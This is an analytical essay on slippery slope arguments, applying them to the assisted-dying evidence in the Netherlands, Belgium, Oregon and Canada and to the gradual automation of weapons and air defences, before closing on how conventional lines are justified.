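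An obvious reply is that perhaps a doctor may end a life only if death would benefit the patient and the patient has asked for it. The philosopher Hallvard Lillehammer argues that Keown's reasoning rests on a fallacy. Jones restates the argument to avoid the fallacy, appealing to general principles of medical decision-making. When a treatment benefits patients who can ask for it, doctors normally think they should also provide it to patients who can't.

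The dispute is then about whether killing is like other treatments. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because we can presume the patient wants to live, but we can't presume that a patient wants to die. So someone who thinks only the patient can give permission for a killing has found a relevant difference between killing and other treatments.

People can also defend B with a no-difference argument. Jefferson gives an example from the debate about cognitive enhancement in *Slippery Slope Arguments*. Some argue that because schools already try to improve pupils' thinking with better teaching and smaller classes, there is no good reason to forbid methods that act directly on the brain.

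Trudy Govier and David Enoch object that the no-difference form defeats itself, because if A is permissible and B isn't, they must differ in some relevant way. Jones answers that the argument can leave open whether A is permissible, as in a proof by contradiction. This is a good answer, but it limits whom the argument can persuade. Someone unsure about voluntary euthanasia may find it convincing, but someone sure that voluntary euthanasia is permissible will conclude that it must differ from B after all.

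The standard example of the sorites form concerns abortion. The argument is that one more day can't turn a foetus into a person, so it seems that either a newborn baby isn't a person or a fertilised egg already is. Van der Burg (1993) notes in *Slippery Slope Arguments by Douglas Walton*, a review of the philosopher's book, that people can use this reasoning both for and against abortion. This reasoning has the same flaw as the argument about heaps, and Jones calls it a fallacy.

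An *empirical slope* is a prediction that doing A will make B more likely. For example, some critics of testing embryos before implantation predict that the testing will lead to eugenics. Someone who makes this prediction can accept that the two practices are very different morally.

In *Which slopes are slippery?* (1995), the philosopher Bernard Williams divides slope arguments into those that object to a horrible result and those that object to an arbitrary one. His example of a horrible result comes from in vitro fertilisation, which produces spare fertilised eggs. Scientists are allowed to experiment on these for a limited time, but critics fear that the limit will keep getting longer until scientists are experimenting on developed embryos.

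Some people object to a limit because it is arbitrary, regardless of what it might lead to. Suppose somebody opposes a law that allows abortion up to a certain week because no week is easier to justify than the one before or after. Evidence that legislators have never moved the limit would reassure the critic of embryo research, but it wouldn't answer this objection, which is about whether an arbitrary limit can be legitimate.

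In van der Burg's view, a slippery slope requires a series of similar actions by the same person, group or institution, so not every warning about distant consequences is a slope argument. If a factory dumps toxic waste in a stream and the waste spreads to a river, the fish and finally people's drinking water, he doesn't count this as a slope because there is only one decision, followed by natural events. He also excludes a quarrel that grows into a vendetta, since each side is reacting to the other. By this definition an arms race isn't a slippery slope either, although people may have just as much reason to fear it.

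### The test for an empirical slope

The strength of an empirical slope argument depends on how much A raises the probability of B, how bad B would be, and how much good A would do. The argument succeeds if

(probability of B with A − probability of B without A) × harm of B > benefit of A.

Suppose legalising a practice would raise the chance of some abuse from 10% to 15%, and the abuse would do ten times as much harm as the practice does good. The expected extra harm is 0.05 × 10, or half the benefit, so legislators should allow the practice. If they used the full 15%, they would calculate the harm as one and a half times the benefit and wrongly forbid the practice. But if the abuse were 50 times as bad as the practice is good, even the five-point rise would justify a ban.

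Some slippery slope arguments rely on the point that even a small chance of a very bad outcome can matter. Van der Burg calls these arguments apocalyptic, and people have used them against nuclear power and cloning. LaFollette (2005) replies in *Living on a Slippery Slope* that a terrible outcome is no reason to avoid an action unless evidence connects the two. He imagines someone who opposes educating the poor because it might lead to a nuclear meltdown. This argument is laughable, even though a meltdown would be as terrible as critics of nuclear power believe.

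A slippery slope with many steps is less likely than it sounds, because every step has to happen. Clarence Darrow described such a slope in 1925, when he defended a Tennessee teacher on trial for teaching evolution. He warned that a ban on teaching it in state schools would spread to private schools, then to books and newspapers, and would end with bigots burning people at the stake. If a slope has ten independent steps and each has a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If each has a 50% chance, it is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

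Real steps are seldom independent, because whatever causes one often causes the next. Suppose a country is equally likely to have or lack a strong political movement behind a series of ten reforms. Each reform has a 95% chance of passing with the movement and a 5% chance without it. Each reform's overall chance is therefore 50%, but the chance that all ten pass is about 30%, some 300 times what it would be if the reforms were independent. Once the first reform passes, the chance that the second will pass rises to 90.5%, because the movement probably exists.

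Blocking the first reform might not prevent the rest, because the movement behind it would remain and the reform may only have been a sign of that movement's strength. Van der Burg illustrates this problem with informed consent, the rule that doctors must explain a treatment and get the patient's agreement. Its spread may have been a symptom of growing respect for autonomy, and the same trend might later lead people to accept practices that alarm its critics. If so, rejecting informed consent would have done little to stop them. The test therefore has to use only the rise in probability that A causes, which may be much smaller than the rise we should infer from seeing A adopted.

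One step can also make later steps less likely, since a reform may provoke a backlash. The safest method is to estimate the probability of each step assuming all earlier steps have happened, and then multiply the estimates.

### How one step can lead to the next

Courts can create slippery slopes through precedent, because judges decide a new case the same way as a similar earlier one, and their decision becomes a precedent for the next. Jefferson, drawing partly on the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, explains that a series of such rulings can move the law much further than the first judges intended. A sorites chain can therefore describe how people come to change a rule, even though it is a bad argument.

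Attitudes may change in a similar way. Williams borrowed an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman about Han van Meegeren, who forged Vermeers. His forgeries got worse over time, but experts kept accepting them because they compared each new one with a group of "Vermeers" that included his earlier fakes. They saw how awful the latest ones were only after they removed all the fakes from the group.

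Some philosophers find it odd to predict that our own values will get worse. Govert den Hartogh asks why people who can now see that B is wrong should expect to lose this ability. One answer is that they usually worry that other people will lose it. Today's legislators may see a clear difference between A and B, while their successors, who grew up with A, may not.

A first step can also make a later one easier. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh gives the example of gun registration, which provides a list of owners that would make it cheaper to confiscate guns. Similarly, once a hospital has trained staff and written procedures for assisted dying, offering it to a new group of patients requires little extra work. This helps people who already wanted to extend it, without anyone having to change their mind about whether doing so is right.

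Enforcement may also weaken. If euthanasia is always illegal, a prosecutor only has to show that a doctor deliberately killed a patient. Once the law allows it on request, the prosecutor must also find out whether the patient really asked, and the patient, who would be the best witness, is dead. Van der Burg, who defends the Dutch system, acknowledges that it is extremely difficult to control legally and depends heavily on trusting doctors.

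Volokh also describes a slope that needs no change in attitudes or costs. Suppose a parliament is considering identity cards, and each of these groups has a third of the votes:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | No cards | Compulsory cards | Voluntary cards |
| Moderates | Voluntary cards | No cards | Compulsory cards |
| Supporters | Compulsory cards | Voluntary cards | No cards |

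The sceptics dislike voluntary cards most because they would cost a lot and achieve little. Compulsory cards would lose a direct vote against no cards by two to one. But moderates and supporters together can introduce voluntary cards, and then sceptics and supporters can make them compulsory. The moderates end up with the result they like least because they voted for their favourite. A majority would still prefer no cards, so this slope also depends on there being no later vote to abolish them.

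These mechanisms can produce slippery slopes, but how often they do is a separate question. Volokh found a case in Princeton, New Jersey, where the vice chairwoman of the regional health commission said in 1993 that restricting cigarette machines was meant to keep cigarettes from minors and was not a slippery slope toward a total ban on smoking in public places. By July 2000 the commission had banned smoking in all public accommodations, including restaurants and taverns. The restriction on machines may have contributed to the ban, but so may the general decline in tolerance for smoking.

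### Experiments on category boundaries

Psychologists have tested whether people find some slippery slope arguments more convincing than others. In *The Slippery Slope Argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) asked 60 psychology students at Cardiff University to rate four arguments from 0 to 10. The arguments concerned euthanasia, identity cards, newspaper deliveries to a small shop, and postal deliveries to houses with vicious dogs. The researchers varied whether the predicted outcome was likely and whether it was very bad or moderately bad.

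In the more alarming version of the euthanasia argument, the British Medical Association had warned that clear guidelines would be hard to write, and the feared result was "medical murder". In the milder version, most hospital patients were unconcerned, and the fear was that other patients would feel their lives were less worthwhile. Across the four topics, students gave the highest ratings when the outcome was likely and very bad, and the lowest when it was unlikely and only moderately bad, which is roughly in line with the test for an empirical slope.

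A second experiment examined how approving one case affects people's judgement of the next. Another 60 students read about a fictional Finnish policy that protected areas with an unusually high number of large animal species. The government had refused to protect areas with 114 and 149 species and had agreed to protect areas with 224 and 259. Half the students then considered an area with 194 species, and the other half considered one with 218. Both groups then judged what would happen to an area with 179.

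Some of the students learned that the government had approved one area and had to decide whether another, with 179 species, also qualified. When the approved area had 194 species, 11 of 15 students said yes. When it had 218, none of 15 did. The nearest case explains the difference, because 179 is closer to 194 than to the rejected area's 149, but closer to 149 than to 218.

The remaining students rated the argument that approving the further area would lead the government to protect the one with 179 species. They gave it an average of 4 out of 10 when the further area had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218. Corner and colleagues conclude that people find a slope argument more convincing when a category is in fact likely to expand.

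Corner (2008), in *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation*, tested whether individuals would change their minds. He asked 40 students about the area with 179 species twice, first after telling them that the government had approved an area with 218, and then after telling them about one with 194. Significantly more said yes the second time, though only half did. Everyone who said yes the first time said yes again.

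Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, report further evidence that people find a slippery slope argument stronger when the first step (A) and the feared outcome (B) are more similar. Jefferson sees a difficulty here for anyone who relies on such arguments, because greater similarity makes people more likely to slide from A to B but also makes A more likely to be wrong for the same reasons as B. An honest opponent should then object to A directly.

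The experiments show that judgements can shift from one case to the next, but counting animal species is very different from deciding who may die. Jefferson points out that similarity is easy to measure with numbers, while people disagree about which moral cases are alike. The students were also trying to work out where a government had drawn its line, and its decisions were good evidence of that. A legislature's decision to permit euthanasia is much weaker evidence that euthanasia is right. Critics of euthanasia fear that people will stop recognising a rule, but the students may have been learning one.

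### The evidence from assisted dying

The Netherlands has the longest record. Every few years, researchers ask Dutch doctors who attended a sample of deaths what they did, and promise them anonymity. The first survey, known as the Remmelink survey after the commission that oversaw it, found that doctors had ended more than a thousand lives in 1990 without an explicit request. Agnes van der Heide and colleagues later published the results for 1990 to 2015. Belgium legalised euthanasia in 2002, and Belgian researchers have run similar surveys in Flanders, the country's Dutch-speaking region.

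| Place and year | Euthanasia on request (share of all deaths) | Life ended without explicit request (share of all deaths) |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 1990 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Netherlands, 2001 | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| Netherlands, 2005 | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Netherlands, 2015 | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| Flanders, 1998 | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Flanders, 2007 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Flanders, 2013 | 4.6% | 1.7% |

Kamisar predicted that voluntary euthanasia would lead doctors to kill patients without their consent. In both places, doctors did this less often at the end of the period than at the start, even though euthanasia on request had become much more common. This is good evidence against a large and continuing slide of the kind he feared.

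The survey evidence is weaker on what legalisation caused. The Dutch had tolerated euthanasia for years before the first survey, so nobody knows how often doctors had ended lives without a request until then. Flanders has a figure from before its law, but another survey found that the rate had already fallen to about 1.5% in 2001, so the law probably didn't cause the fall. Jones points out that doctors can also hasten death by withdrawing treatment or by sedating a patient until death, and a change in these practices could hide a change in euthanasia or in ending lives without a request. He also warns against comparing two selectively chosen years. Supporters of legalisation could once cite the fall in Dutch euthanasia between 2001 and 2005, but by 2015 the rate was higher than ever.

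Oregon has allowed doctors to prescribe lethal drugs since 1997, but only to adults whom they expect to die within six months, and patients must take the drugs themselves. Deaths under the law grew from 16 in 1998 to more than 350 in 2023. Legislators have shortened the waiting period for some patients and dropped the requirement to live in the state, but they have kept the six-month limit. A law can therefore be used much more often without covering new kinds of illness.

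In June 2016 Canada's Parliament legalised medical assistance in dying for adults whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable. A Quebec court ruled this limit unconstitutional in 2019, and in 2021 Parliament opened a second route, called Track 2, for people who weren't near death. The court's ruling illustrates how the principle behind one law can lead to a wider one. If the purpose is to relieve unbearable suffering, a patient who will suffer for another 20 years seems to have at least as strong a claim as one who will die soon.

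Assisted deaths in Canada rose from 1,018 in 2016 to 16,499 in 2024, about 5% of all deaths (Vachon, *Canada's MAiD Regime Faces a Reckoning*, 2026). Cardus, a think tank that opposes the practice, says this is far from what courts and political leaders had led people to expect (*Latest Data Confirm MAiD Has Gone from Exceptional to Routine*, 2025). But only 4.4% of the people who died this way in 2024, a little over 700, were on Track 2 (The Canadian Press, *Most assisted deaths in Canada come after cancer diagnosis, annual report finds*, 2025), so nearly all the growth came from the kind of patient that the original law covered.

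Growth in MAID deaths has also slowed, from 36.8% between 2019 and 2020 to 6.9% between 2023 and 2024 (Kirkey, 2025, *More than 16,000 Canadians died by MAID in 2024*). According to the government's report on those figures, the numbers are beginning to stabilise, but it will take several more years to identify the long-term trend.

The most contested extension is to people whose only condition is a mental illness. In 2021 Parliament excluded them for two years, then extended the exclusion by one year in 2023 and by three more in 2024, to 17 March 2027. On 7 October 2026 Parliament defeated a private member's bill to make the exclusion permanent, by 187 votes to 141, as Schadenberg (2026) reports in *Canadian Parliament Defeats Bill to Ban Euthanasia of Mentally Ill People*. But the justice minister announced the same day that the government would itself exclude these patients indefinitely.

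The government introduced its bill on 27 October. According to The Link's *Canada proposes indefinite exclusion for people with mental illnesses seeking MAID*, the bill would block the extension of assisted death to people with mental illnesses, but it would also let people request an assisted death in advance. This could allow doctors to end the lives of patients who have since lost the ability to consent, which is closer to the practice Keown warned about, though these patients would have asked beforehand.

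Magennis and Carlson (2026), who support wider access to assisted dying, complain in *Federal Government to Indefinitely Extend Mental Illness Exclusion* that a temporary exclusion is about to become indefinite. In their view, Canada has gone down a slope toward restriction, one short extension at a time.

Both sides can cite this evidence because they mean different outcomes by B. If B is killing patients without a request, the Dutch and Flemish surveys are reassuring. If B is allowing euthanasia for more kinds of patient, the Netherlands and Canada did what critics predicted, while Oregon mostly didn't. Jones says advocates and opponents are in a "continual struggle to out-narrate one another".

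Van der Burg describes two accounts of the Dutch euthanasia debate. He thinks many Americans believe that the Dutch first allowed euthanasia for dying patients who asked for it, then dropped one condition after another until they were discussing comatose patients, psychiatric patients and severely disabled newborns. Most Dutch doctors and lawyers believe that their country started with the easiest cases and went on to debate harder ones, along a "winding road". He prefers the Dutch account and suggests that Americans see more danger partly because they trust doctors less and may face huge hospital bills.

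The two versions largely agree on the order of events. They disagree about whether the later cases are wrong, which surveys of doctors can't settle. They also disagree about whether the Dutch would have debated those cases anyway. Answering that would require knowing what would have happened if the country had never tolerated euthanasia.

### Sceptics and defenders

LaFollette thinks people should avoid slippery slope arguments in moral debate, even though some are sound. He gives the example of an alcoholic who wants one drink at an office party after two years without any. The alcoholic's counsellor has good reason to say no because he has a history of relapsing after a single drink. If she has this evidence, she doesn't need a slope argument, and if she lacks it, her warning is unduly cautious, since many people drink without becoming alcoholics.

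He also objects that people mostly use slope arguments to defend existing practices, including unjust ones. In 1792 Thomas Taylor published a parody of Mary Wollstonecraft's book on the rights of women, suggesting that the same reasoning would lead to rights for animals. Opponents of abolition warned that freed slaves might become governors and judges. These critics correctly predicted that small reforms would lead to larger ones, but they were wrong to think the larger reforms would be bad.

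LaFollette is right that slippery slope arguments should rest mostly on evidence. But a new practice often has no record to examine, as was the case when Kamisar wrote in 1958. Describing how legislators might get from A to B is still useful then, because it shows what to measure later and where a safeguard could help. LaFollette's historical examples are a good reason to ask whether B is really wrong, and we should ask the same about any predicted harm.

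Enoch makes a different objection, which is itself a slippery slope argument. He accepts that some slope arguments are good but thinks people are poor at telling them from bad ones. He concludes that we should avoid both, because using the good ones encourages the bad. Corner replies that the students in his experiments consistently distinguished between strong and weak arguments. This counts against Enoch's claim about people's abilities, but the students judged short scenarios that told them how likely the outcome was. In politics, people have to estimate this themselves, and their opinions may affect the result. PsyPost's *Conservatives are more prone to slippery slope thinking* describes an analysis of over 57,000 Reddit comments, in which slope arguments were more common in conservative communities and tended to receive more approval from other users.

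Fumagalli (2020), in *Slipping on slippery slope arguments*, rejects general advice against using these arguments. He identifies several mechanisms that produce real slopes and concludes that we should judge each argument individually, with the burden of justifying it on the person who makes it. Jones goes further in defending logical slopes, arguing that a principle exerts a constant pressure that other social forces don't. On his view, people who accept the reasons for voluntary euthanasia will keep finding that those reasons apply to more patients. Canada's Track 2 fits this account well, but the decision on mental illness doesn't, because the government chose to exclude psychiatric patients even though the principle of relieving suffering applies to them too.

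Van der Burg (2012), in *Slippery Slope Arguments*, falls between the two camps, holding that slope arguments are seldom fully convincing but can shift the burden of proof, especially in law. This seems the most reasonable view of empirical slopes. A plausible mechanism leading from a reform to a harmful next step is a good reason to ask reformers how they will prevent that step. It is a good reason to reject the reform only if they have no adequate answer and the expected harm exceeds the benefit.

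### Questions for anyone who claims there is a slope

1. What exactly is B, and why is it wrong? "More euthanasia" could mean more patients using the existing rules, wider rules, or more killing without consent.
2. Is the claim that A commits us to B, or that A will cause B? Evidence about Dutch doctors is relevant only to the causal claim.
3. If A commits us to B, which principle justifies both, and could someone defend A for a different reason?
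4. If A will cause B, who would take each step, and what would make them more willing or able to take it?
5. How likely is B if we reject A? A social trend that produces both will continue whether or not one law passes.
6. What would we expect to see if there were no slope? Someone who counts both a rise and a fall in reported cases as confirmation isn't making a testable prediction.
7. What would we lose by rejecting A, and could a safeguard prevent B at a lower cost? For a ban on assisted dying, the loss includes the suffering of patients who would have chosen to die.

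## Whether human control over weapons is eroding step by step

People who warn that armies are gradually losing control of their weapons may fear either of two outcomes. One is empty supervision, where an operator is on duty but has too little time or information to stop a bad attack. The other is independent choice, where a weapon selects which people to attack and nobody checks the selection. A ship's gun that shoots only at missiles can lead to empty supervision without any machine choosing a human victim, so evidence for one outcome isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

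Four mechanisms might lead to these outcomes: radio jamming, the speed of combat, software updates, and habits that change what people accept as adequate control.

### Jamming and terminal guidance

A pilot may lose a radio-controlled drone when the enemy jams its signal, so a drone that can finish the attack alone is more useful. In *Slippery Slope*, a study of arms makers written for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Slijper (2019) lists the ability to work where remote control is impossible among the reasons for building autonomous weapons. Communication is also difficult under water, even without jamming.

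Drone pilots on both sides in Ukraine face jamming daily, and a common countermeasure is terminal guidance. The pilot marks a vehicle on the video feed, and software steers the drone into it even if the link fails. Because a human has chosen the target, such a drone belongs with the guided weapons in steps 2 to 4 of the series. The pilot may be unable to call off the drone in the last seconds, just as a gunner can't call off a shell after firing it.

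A drone chooses its own target if the pilot sends it to attack any tank it finds on a stretch of road. This could use much the same camera and recognition software as terminal guidance, which therefore probably makes independent choice cheaper to develop, just as a gun register would make confiscation cheaper. But jamming doesn't always give armies a reason to take this further step. If the signal fails only near the target, the pilot can mark the target beforehand. Engineers have also responded to jamming by protecting the pilot's link to the drone. Both armies fly drones that unreel a long optical fibre to carry the pilot's commands without radio.

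There is little public evidence of weapons making independent choices in battle. In November 2026 an Associated Press story on ABC News cited activists as saying that armies had in select instances used drones able to strike independently, but not widely. Activists have little reason to understate the danger, though they have some reason to say that it isn't too late for a treaty. The story doesn't identify the weapons or the conflicts, so it is weak evidence about any particular strike. *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) describes human agency as decreasing, but weapons completely beyond human control as largely a conceptual possibility.

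A weapon may also be capable of more than an army lets it do. According to the policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, soldiers usually approve attacks by loitering munitions, but some of these weapons appear able to use force without approval. If so, human control over these weapons depends on an instruction that commanders could quickly change, and outsiders would struggle to find out whether they had.

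### Speed and the six-second veto

Anderson and Waxman (2017) explain in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* why speed favours automation. Other things being equal, the faster system wins, so an army has a reason to stop waiting for an operator's approval and give the operator only a veto. Automating the aircraft or ship that carries a weapon can add to the pressure, because the weapon may have to operate as fast as the vehicle does.

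The most detailed evidence comes from air defence. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 systems that at least 60 states have used. They drew on manufacturers' brochures, government documents, databases and press reports to find out what each system does automatically and how upgrades have changed it. Where they could, they also recorded its response time and how many targets it can handle at once. In automatic mode, several short-range systems, including the Goalkeeper and the Pantsir-S1, reportedly engage a target about six seconds after detecting it.

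If an operator has six seconds to respond, and needs two to notice an alert and one to press the abort button, three seconds remain to work out whether the radar has found a missile or an airliner. Bode and Watts reasonably doubt that anyone can deliberate in this time. They warn that their sources are incomplete and their entries only indicative, but the actual response times would have to be much longer than reported for the operator to have a meaningful veto.

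These figures are good evidence that human supervision can be meaningless in practice, but they don't establish that it has weakened over time. Navies began using automatic close-in guns around 1980 because existing defences reacted too slowly to low-flying missiles, so the guns were meant to engage very quickly from the start. Bode and Watts do report later changes that increased speed further, such as an upgrade that helped the Goalkeeper detect and switch targets faster. Measuring any decline in supervision would require knowing how much time earlier versions left their crews to intervene.

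The pressure for speed also comes from an arms race, so a navy that gave up its automatic guns would still face the missiles.

### Five shootdowns

Bode and Watts also examined five occasions on which air defences shot down civilian or friendly aircraft.

| Aircraft | System | Deaths | Time to decide | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | Aegis | 290 | About four minutes | An American crew took a climbing airliner for a descending fighter |
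| British Tornado and American F-18, 2003 | Patriot | 3 in total | About one minute for the Tornado | The system classified the Tornado as a missile, and the crew trusted it |
| Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, 2014 | Buk | 298 | Unknown | The crew probably took the airliner for a military transport |
| Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 2020 | Tor-M1 | 176 | About ten seconds | An Iranian crew reportedly took the airliner for a cruise missile |

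The shrinking times don't show a trend, because they come from different systems in different situations. It also isn't clear that greater autonomy caused most of these deaths. In 1988 the captain of the USS Vincennes decided to fire, although the ship's Aegis system correctly showed the airliner climbing. A nearby frigate without Aegis had the same radar data, but its captain held fire because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a fighter. Bode and Watts think the Iranian crew was probably operating in manual mode too, and the level of human control over the Buk is uncertain.

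A rule requiring a human to press the button would therefore not have saved the passengers on Flight 655, and probably not those on Flight 752. This supports Bode and Watts's view that a human presence isn't enough. But they chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases don't show how often supervision fails, or whether it failed less often before automation.

The Patriot is the best evidence of one step leading to another. Between the Gulf Wars of 1991 and 2003, the US Army became so confident in the automatic mode that it used less experienced crews and trained them less. The officer who made the decision about the Tornado was a 22-year-old fresh from training. Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the 2003 invasion hit friendly aircraft. Trust in the machine had left its operators less able to notice its mistakes. This is one way human control can erode step by step,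 though the evidence concerns a single system.

### Software updates

The Patriot also shows how an update can change the operator's job without replacing the weapon. Shortly before the 1991 war, its manufacturer added the ability to intercept ballistic missiles. These arrive too fast for a person to manage each engagement, so the army used the automatic mode. The same batteries could also encounter ordinary aircraft, which were harder to classify. Automation that made sense against missiles was therefore also running when friendly pilots flew past.

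An update could go further and remove the operator altogether. Slijper describes a Lockheed Martin experiment with "dialable autonomy", in which the operator can fly an aircraft directly or let it work out how to complete its mission and then request permission to proceed. Removing that request might take only a small change to the software. This is an inference, however. Bode and Watts document operators with less and less to do, but not an update that removed the operator entirely.

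Upgrades can also give people more control. An upgrade to the French Crotale added an infrared camera so its operators could see whether a mark on the radar was a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. Counting software updates is therefore a poor way to measure the loss of control.

### Whether practice has lowered the standard

Bode and Watts's most ambitious claim is that decades of use have created an unspoken norm that a minimal human role is acceptable. An article in E-International Relations makes a similar argument about drones and other forms of remote warfare. If this is right, diplomats could agree to require "meaningful human control" when armies already take the phrase to mean very little.

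There is some evidence that human control over weapons is eroding step by step. Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before missile defences such as the Patriot use lethal fire, but nobody has defined the phrase. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the US Army, thinks that in practice little more than a "warm body" at the controls satisfies the rule. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control, although their operators have only seconds to intervene.

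The campaign's reasons were that these systems shoot at munitions, work in fairly controlled settings and let a human override them. Someone could have accepted the same reasons in 1980, so agreeing with them now doesn't prove that standards have fallen. Experts could discover that van Meegeren's forgeries were getting worse by comparing them with genuine Vermeers. There is no similar original to compare today's standard with, because the organisation Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" only in 2013, long after navies had installed the guns. Bode and Watts have good evidence that the standard is low, but much weaker evidence that it has fallen.

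An unspoken norm is also hard to test, because governments' silence can look like acceptance. One check is how militaries respond when control fails. After the 1988 disaster, the US Navy began a seven-year research project and redesigned the Aegis displays. After the 2003 shootdowns, Patriot crews had to get specific authorisation from Air Force controllers before firing. Hawley thought this effectively took the Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles leave so little time to ask. The Americans had accepted a serious loss of military capability to restore some human control.

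Bode and Watts reply that such changes were tactical and that no government went on to reconsider automation itself. This is fair, but people who have quietly accepted a lower standard don't usually put so much effort into raising it again.

### The survey of arms makers

In Slijper's survey, PAX asked 50 companies whether they were developing lethal autonomous weapons or key components of them, and whether they had a policy against contributing to such weapons. Eleven responded and eight answered the questions. PAX rated four of the 50 as "best practice", 16 as "medium concern" and 30 as "high concern".

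A company could receive the worst rating by working on relevant technology and not giving a meaningful reply. Only one American company responded, and PAX found Chinese companies very hard to reach by email. The ratings therefore measure openness as much as conduct, and Slijper draws no conclusions about how autonomous the products are. PAX also picked companies partly because they made relevant weapons, so we can't infer that 60% of the whole industry deserves high concern.

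A single survey can't establish a trend. For evidence of one, Slijper relies on product descriptions and the growing number of companies and countries making such weapons, especially loitering munitions that can search larger areas for longer. These developments are real, but Slijper's claim that such weapons are "just one step away" from operating without meaningful control is a prediction.

Company statements are an uncertain guide to whether human control over weapons is eroding. Lockheed Martin called one of its anti-ship missiles autonomous until 2014, and many companies that once advertised autonomy now emphasise a human in the loop. This may reflect a change in marketing more than a change in the weapons. BAE Systems wrote in 2018 that there should always be a human in the loop for decisions to use lethal force, but told PAX only that there must be "human input". Slijper notes that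 "input" suggests a more distant role than "control".

The "best practice" group includes the Italian company Leonardo, although its policy accepts a human *on* the loop, an arrangement that Bode and Watts found could provide no meaningful control. Campaigners may therefore be rewarding promises that allow human control to consist of only a six-second veto.

Other companies in the group have set stricter limits. The British company QinetiQ prohibits developing any system that can fire without human intervention, and Estonia's Milrem says it automates only how its ground vehicles move. Commercial pressure may end these policies, but they are evidence that a company can automate driving without going on to automate shooting.

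### The case for developing standards gradually

Anderson and Waxman draw a different conclusion from gradual automation. In *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, they describe lethal autonomous machines as inevitable. They also think a treaty written too early would consist of abstractions about machines nobody has built.

Instead, they want the states furthest ahead in this technology, such as the United States and its allies, to compare designs and legal interpretations informally. Engineers and lawyers could then turn general duties into testable standards, such as how reliably a weapon must recognise its targets. A treaty might follow once states' practices had converged. They warn that negotiating sooner would lock governments into rigid positions. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, they add that a ban would mostly attract states with little invested in these weapons, and that the most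 worrying actors might break it.

Anderson and Waxman also dispute how bad it would be to lose the human decision at the end of the slope. They think the law should judge a weapon by the harm it does, without preferring humans to machines. A system could even follow stricter rules than the law requires, such as holding fire whenever it detects any civilian. They would accept losing the human decision if the system killed fewer civilians than soldiers would. However, they admit that their own position carries a similar risk, because the hope that technology will overcome soldiers' failings may keep people from dealing with those failings directly.

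Developing standards gradually suits weapons that keep changing, but the proposal depends on practice being a good guide. If armies converge on six seconds of supervision, a treaty based on existing practice would permit it. Bode and Watts suggest a minimum that doesn't depend on current practice. They say operators should understand how the system picks targets and where it goes wrong, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice. States could keep this minimum fixed while developing detailed standards step by step.

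Politics is a more serious obstacle to a ban than the small steps by which autonomy grows, which do not by themselves make a ban unworkable. The United Nations talks work by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement, and activists accuse Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. A country could still block an agreement even if everyone agreed on exactly where autonomy begins.

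### A slide or separate decisions

The test for an empirical slope counts only the extra risk that an earlier step creates. Faster missiles and better jamming would push armies toward autonomy whether or not they had adopted terminal guidance or automatic air defences. The earlier steps add to the risk by weakening operators' skills, for which the Patriot air defence system provides good evidence. It is also reasonable to infer from shared software that each step makes the next one cheaper. Earlier steps may also lead people to expect less human control, which is plausible, but there is no baseline to measure the change against.

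Officials also made separate decisions to use the Patriot against ballistic missiles, to run it automatically, and to train its crews less. Separate decisions can still erode human control step by step if each makes the next more likely, as happened with the Patriot until 2003, when two shootdowns led the Americans to reverse course. Across air defence as a whole, people in some situations now supervise in name only, but much of the loss of control may have happened at the start, when navies bought guns that were faster than their crews.

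The evidence on drones so far fits a series of separate decisions better than a gradual erosion of human control. Pilots commonly use terminal guidance, but only isolated reports describe drones choosing targets on their own, and the same companies and armies could adopt the first without the second. Secrecy makes this judgement tentative. It would prove mistaken if armies that adopted terminal guidance later let the same drones choose among targets and treated the change as a routine update.

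That possibility justifies a safeguard at the step itself, such as a separate review before anyone removes the need for a human to mark the target. It is a much weaker reason to give up terminal guidance, because a review would address the danger directly and sacrifice far less.

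## Conventional lines and their justification

A separate review before anyone removes the human who marks the target would need a line, and people would ask why it goes there and not one small step earlier or later. Someone could answer by naming a morally relevant property that begins at that point, which would make the line a principled one. Conventionalists don't need such a property. They think a line can be worth having even if nobody can show that its exact place is better than the places next to it. Their argument goes like this:

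- Without a line, people will end up somewhere bad.
- Several places for the line would do about equally well.
- The line works only if people can recognise it and rely on others to keep to it.
- Therefore, people should settle on one of those places and keep to it, even though they could have settled on another.

A council can explain why a street beside a school needs a speed limit, even if it can't explain why the limit is 30 miles per hour rather than 31. Williams defends such lines against people whose only objection is that they are arbitrary. A good reason to draw a line somewhere still holds even if the line could have gone elsewhere. He also separates reasonable distinctions, which have a decent argument behind them, from effective ones, which people can keep to under pressure. A rule that lets officers skip human approval "in an emergency" makes a reasonable distinction, but it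 may not be effective, because any officer who wants to skip approval can describe the situation as an emergency.

The argument doesn't justify every line. Software that suggests the next word of an email doesn't need a limit, because nothing very bad happens without one. And if one place to draw a line is clearly better than all the others, people should choose it for that reason, and the line is no longer merely conventional.

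### How people settle on one place

Some conventions last without anyone enforcing them. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis described his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone company used to cut off local calls after three minutes. To reconnect, one person had to call back while the other waited, because if both called, both got a busy signal. Residents came to expect the original caller to call back, though it would have worked just as well if the other person had. Lewis defines a convention as a regular way of acting that people prefer to follow as long as others do, and that they expect others to follow. There must also be an alternative that would have worked if everyone had followed it instead, and everyone must know all this about everyone else.

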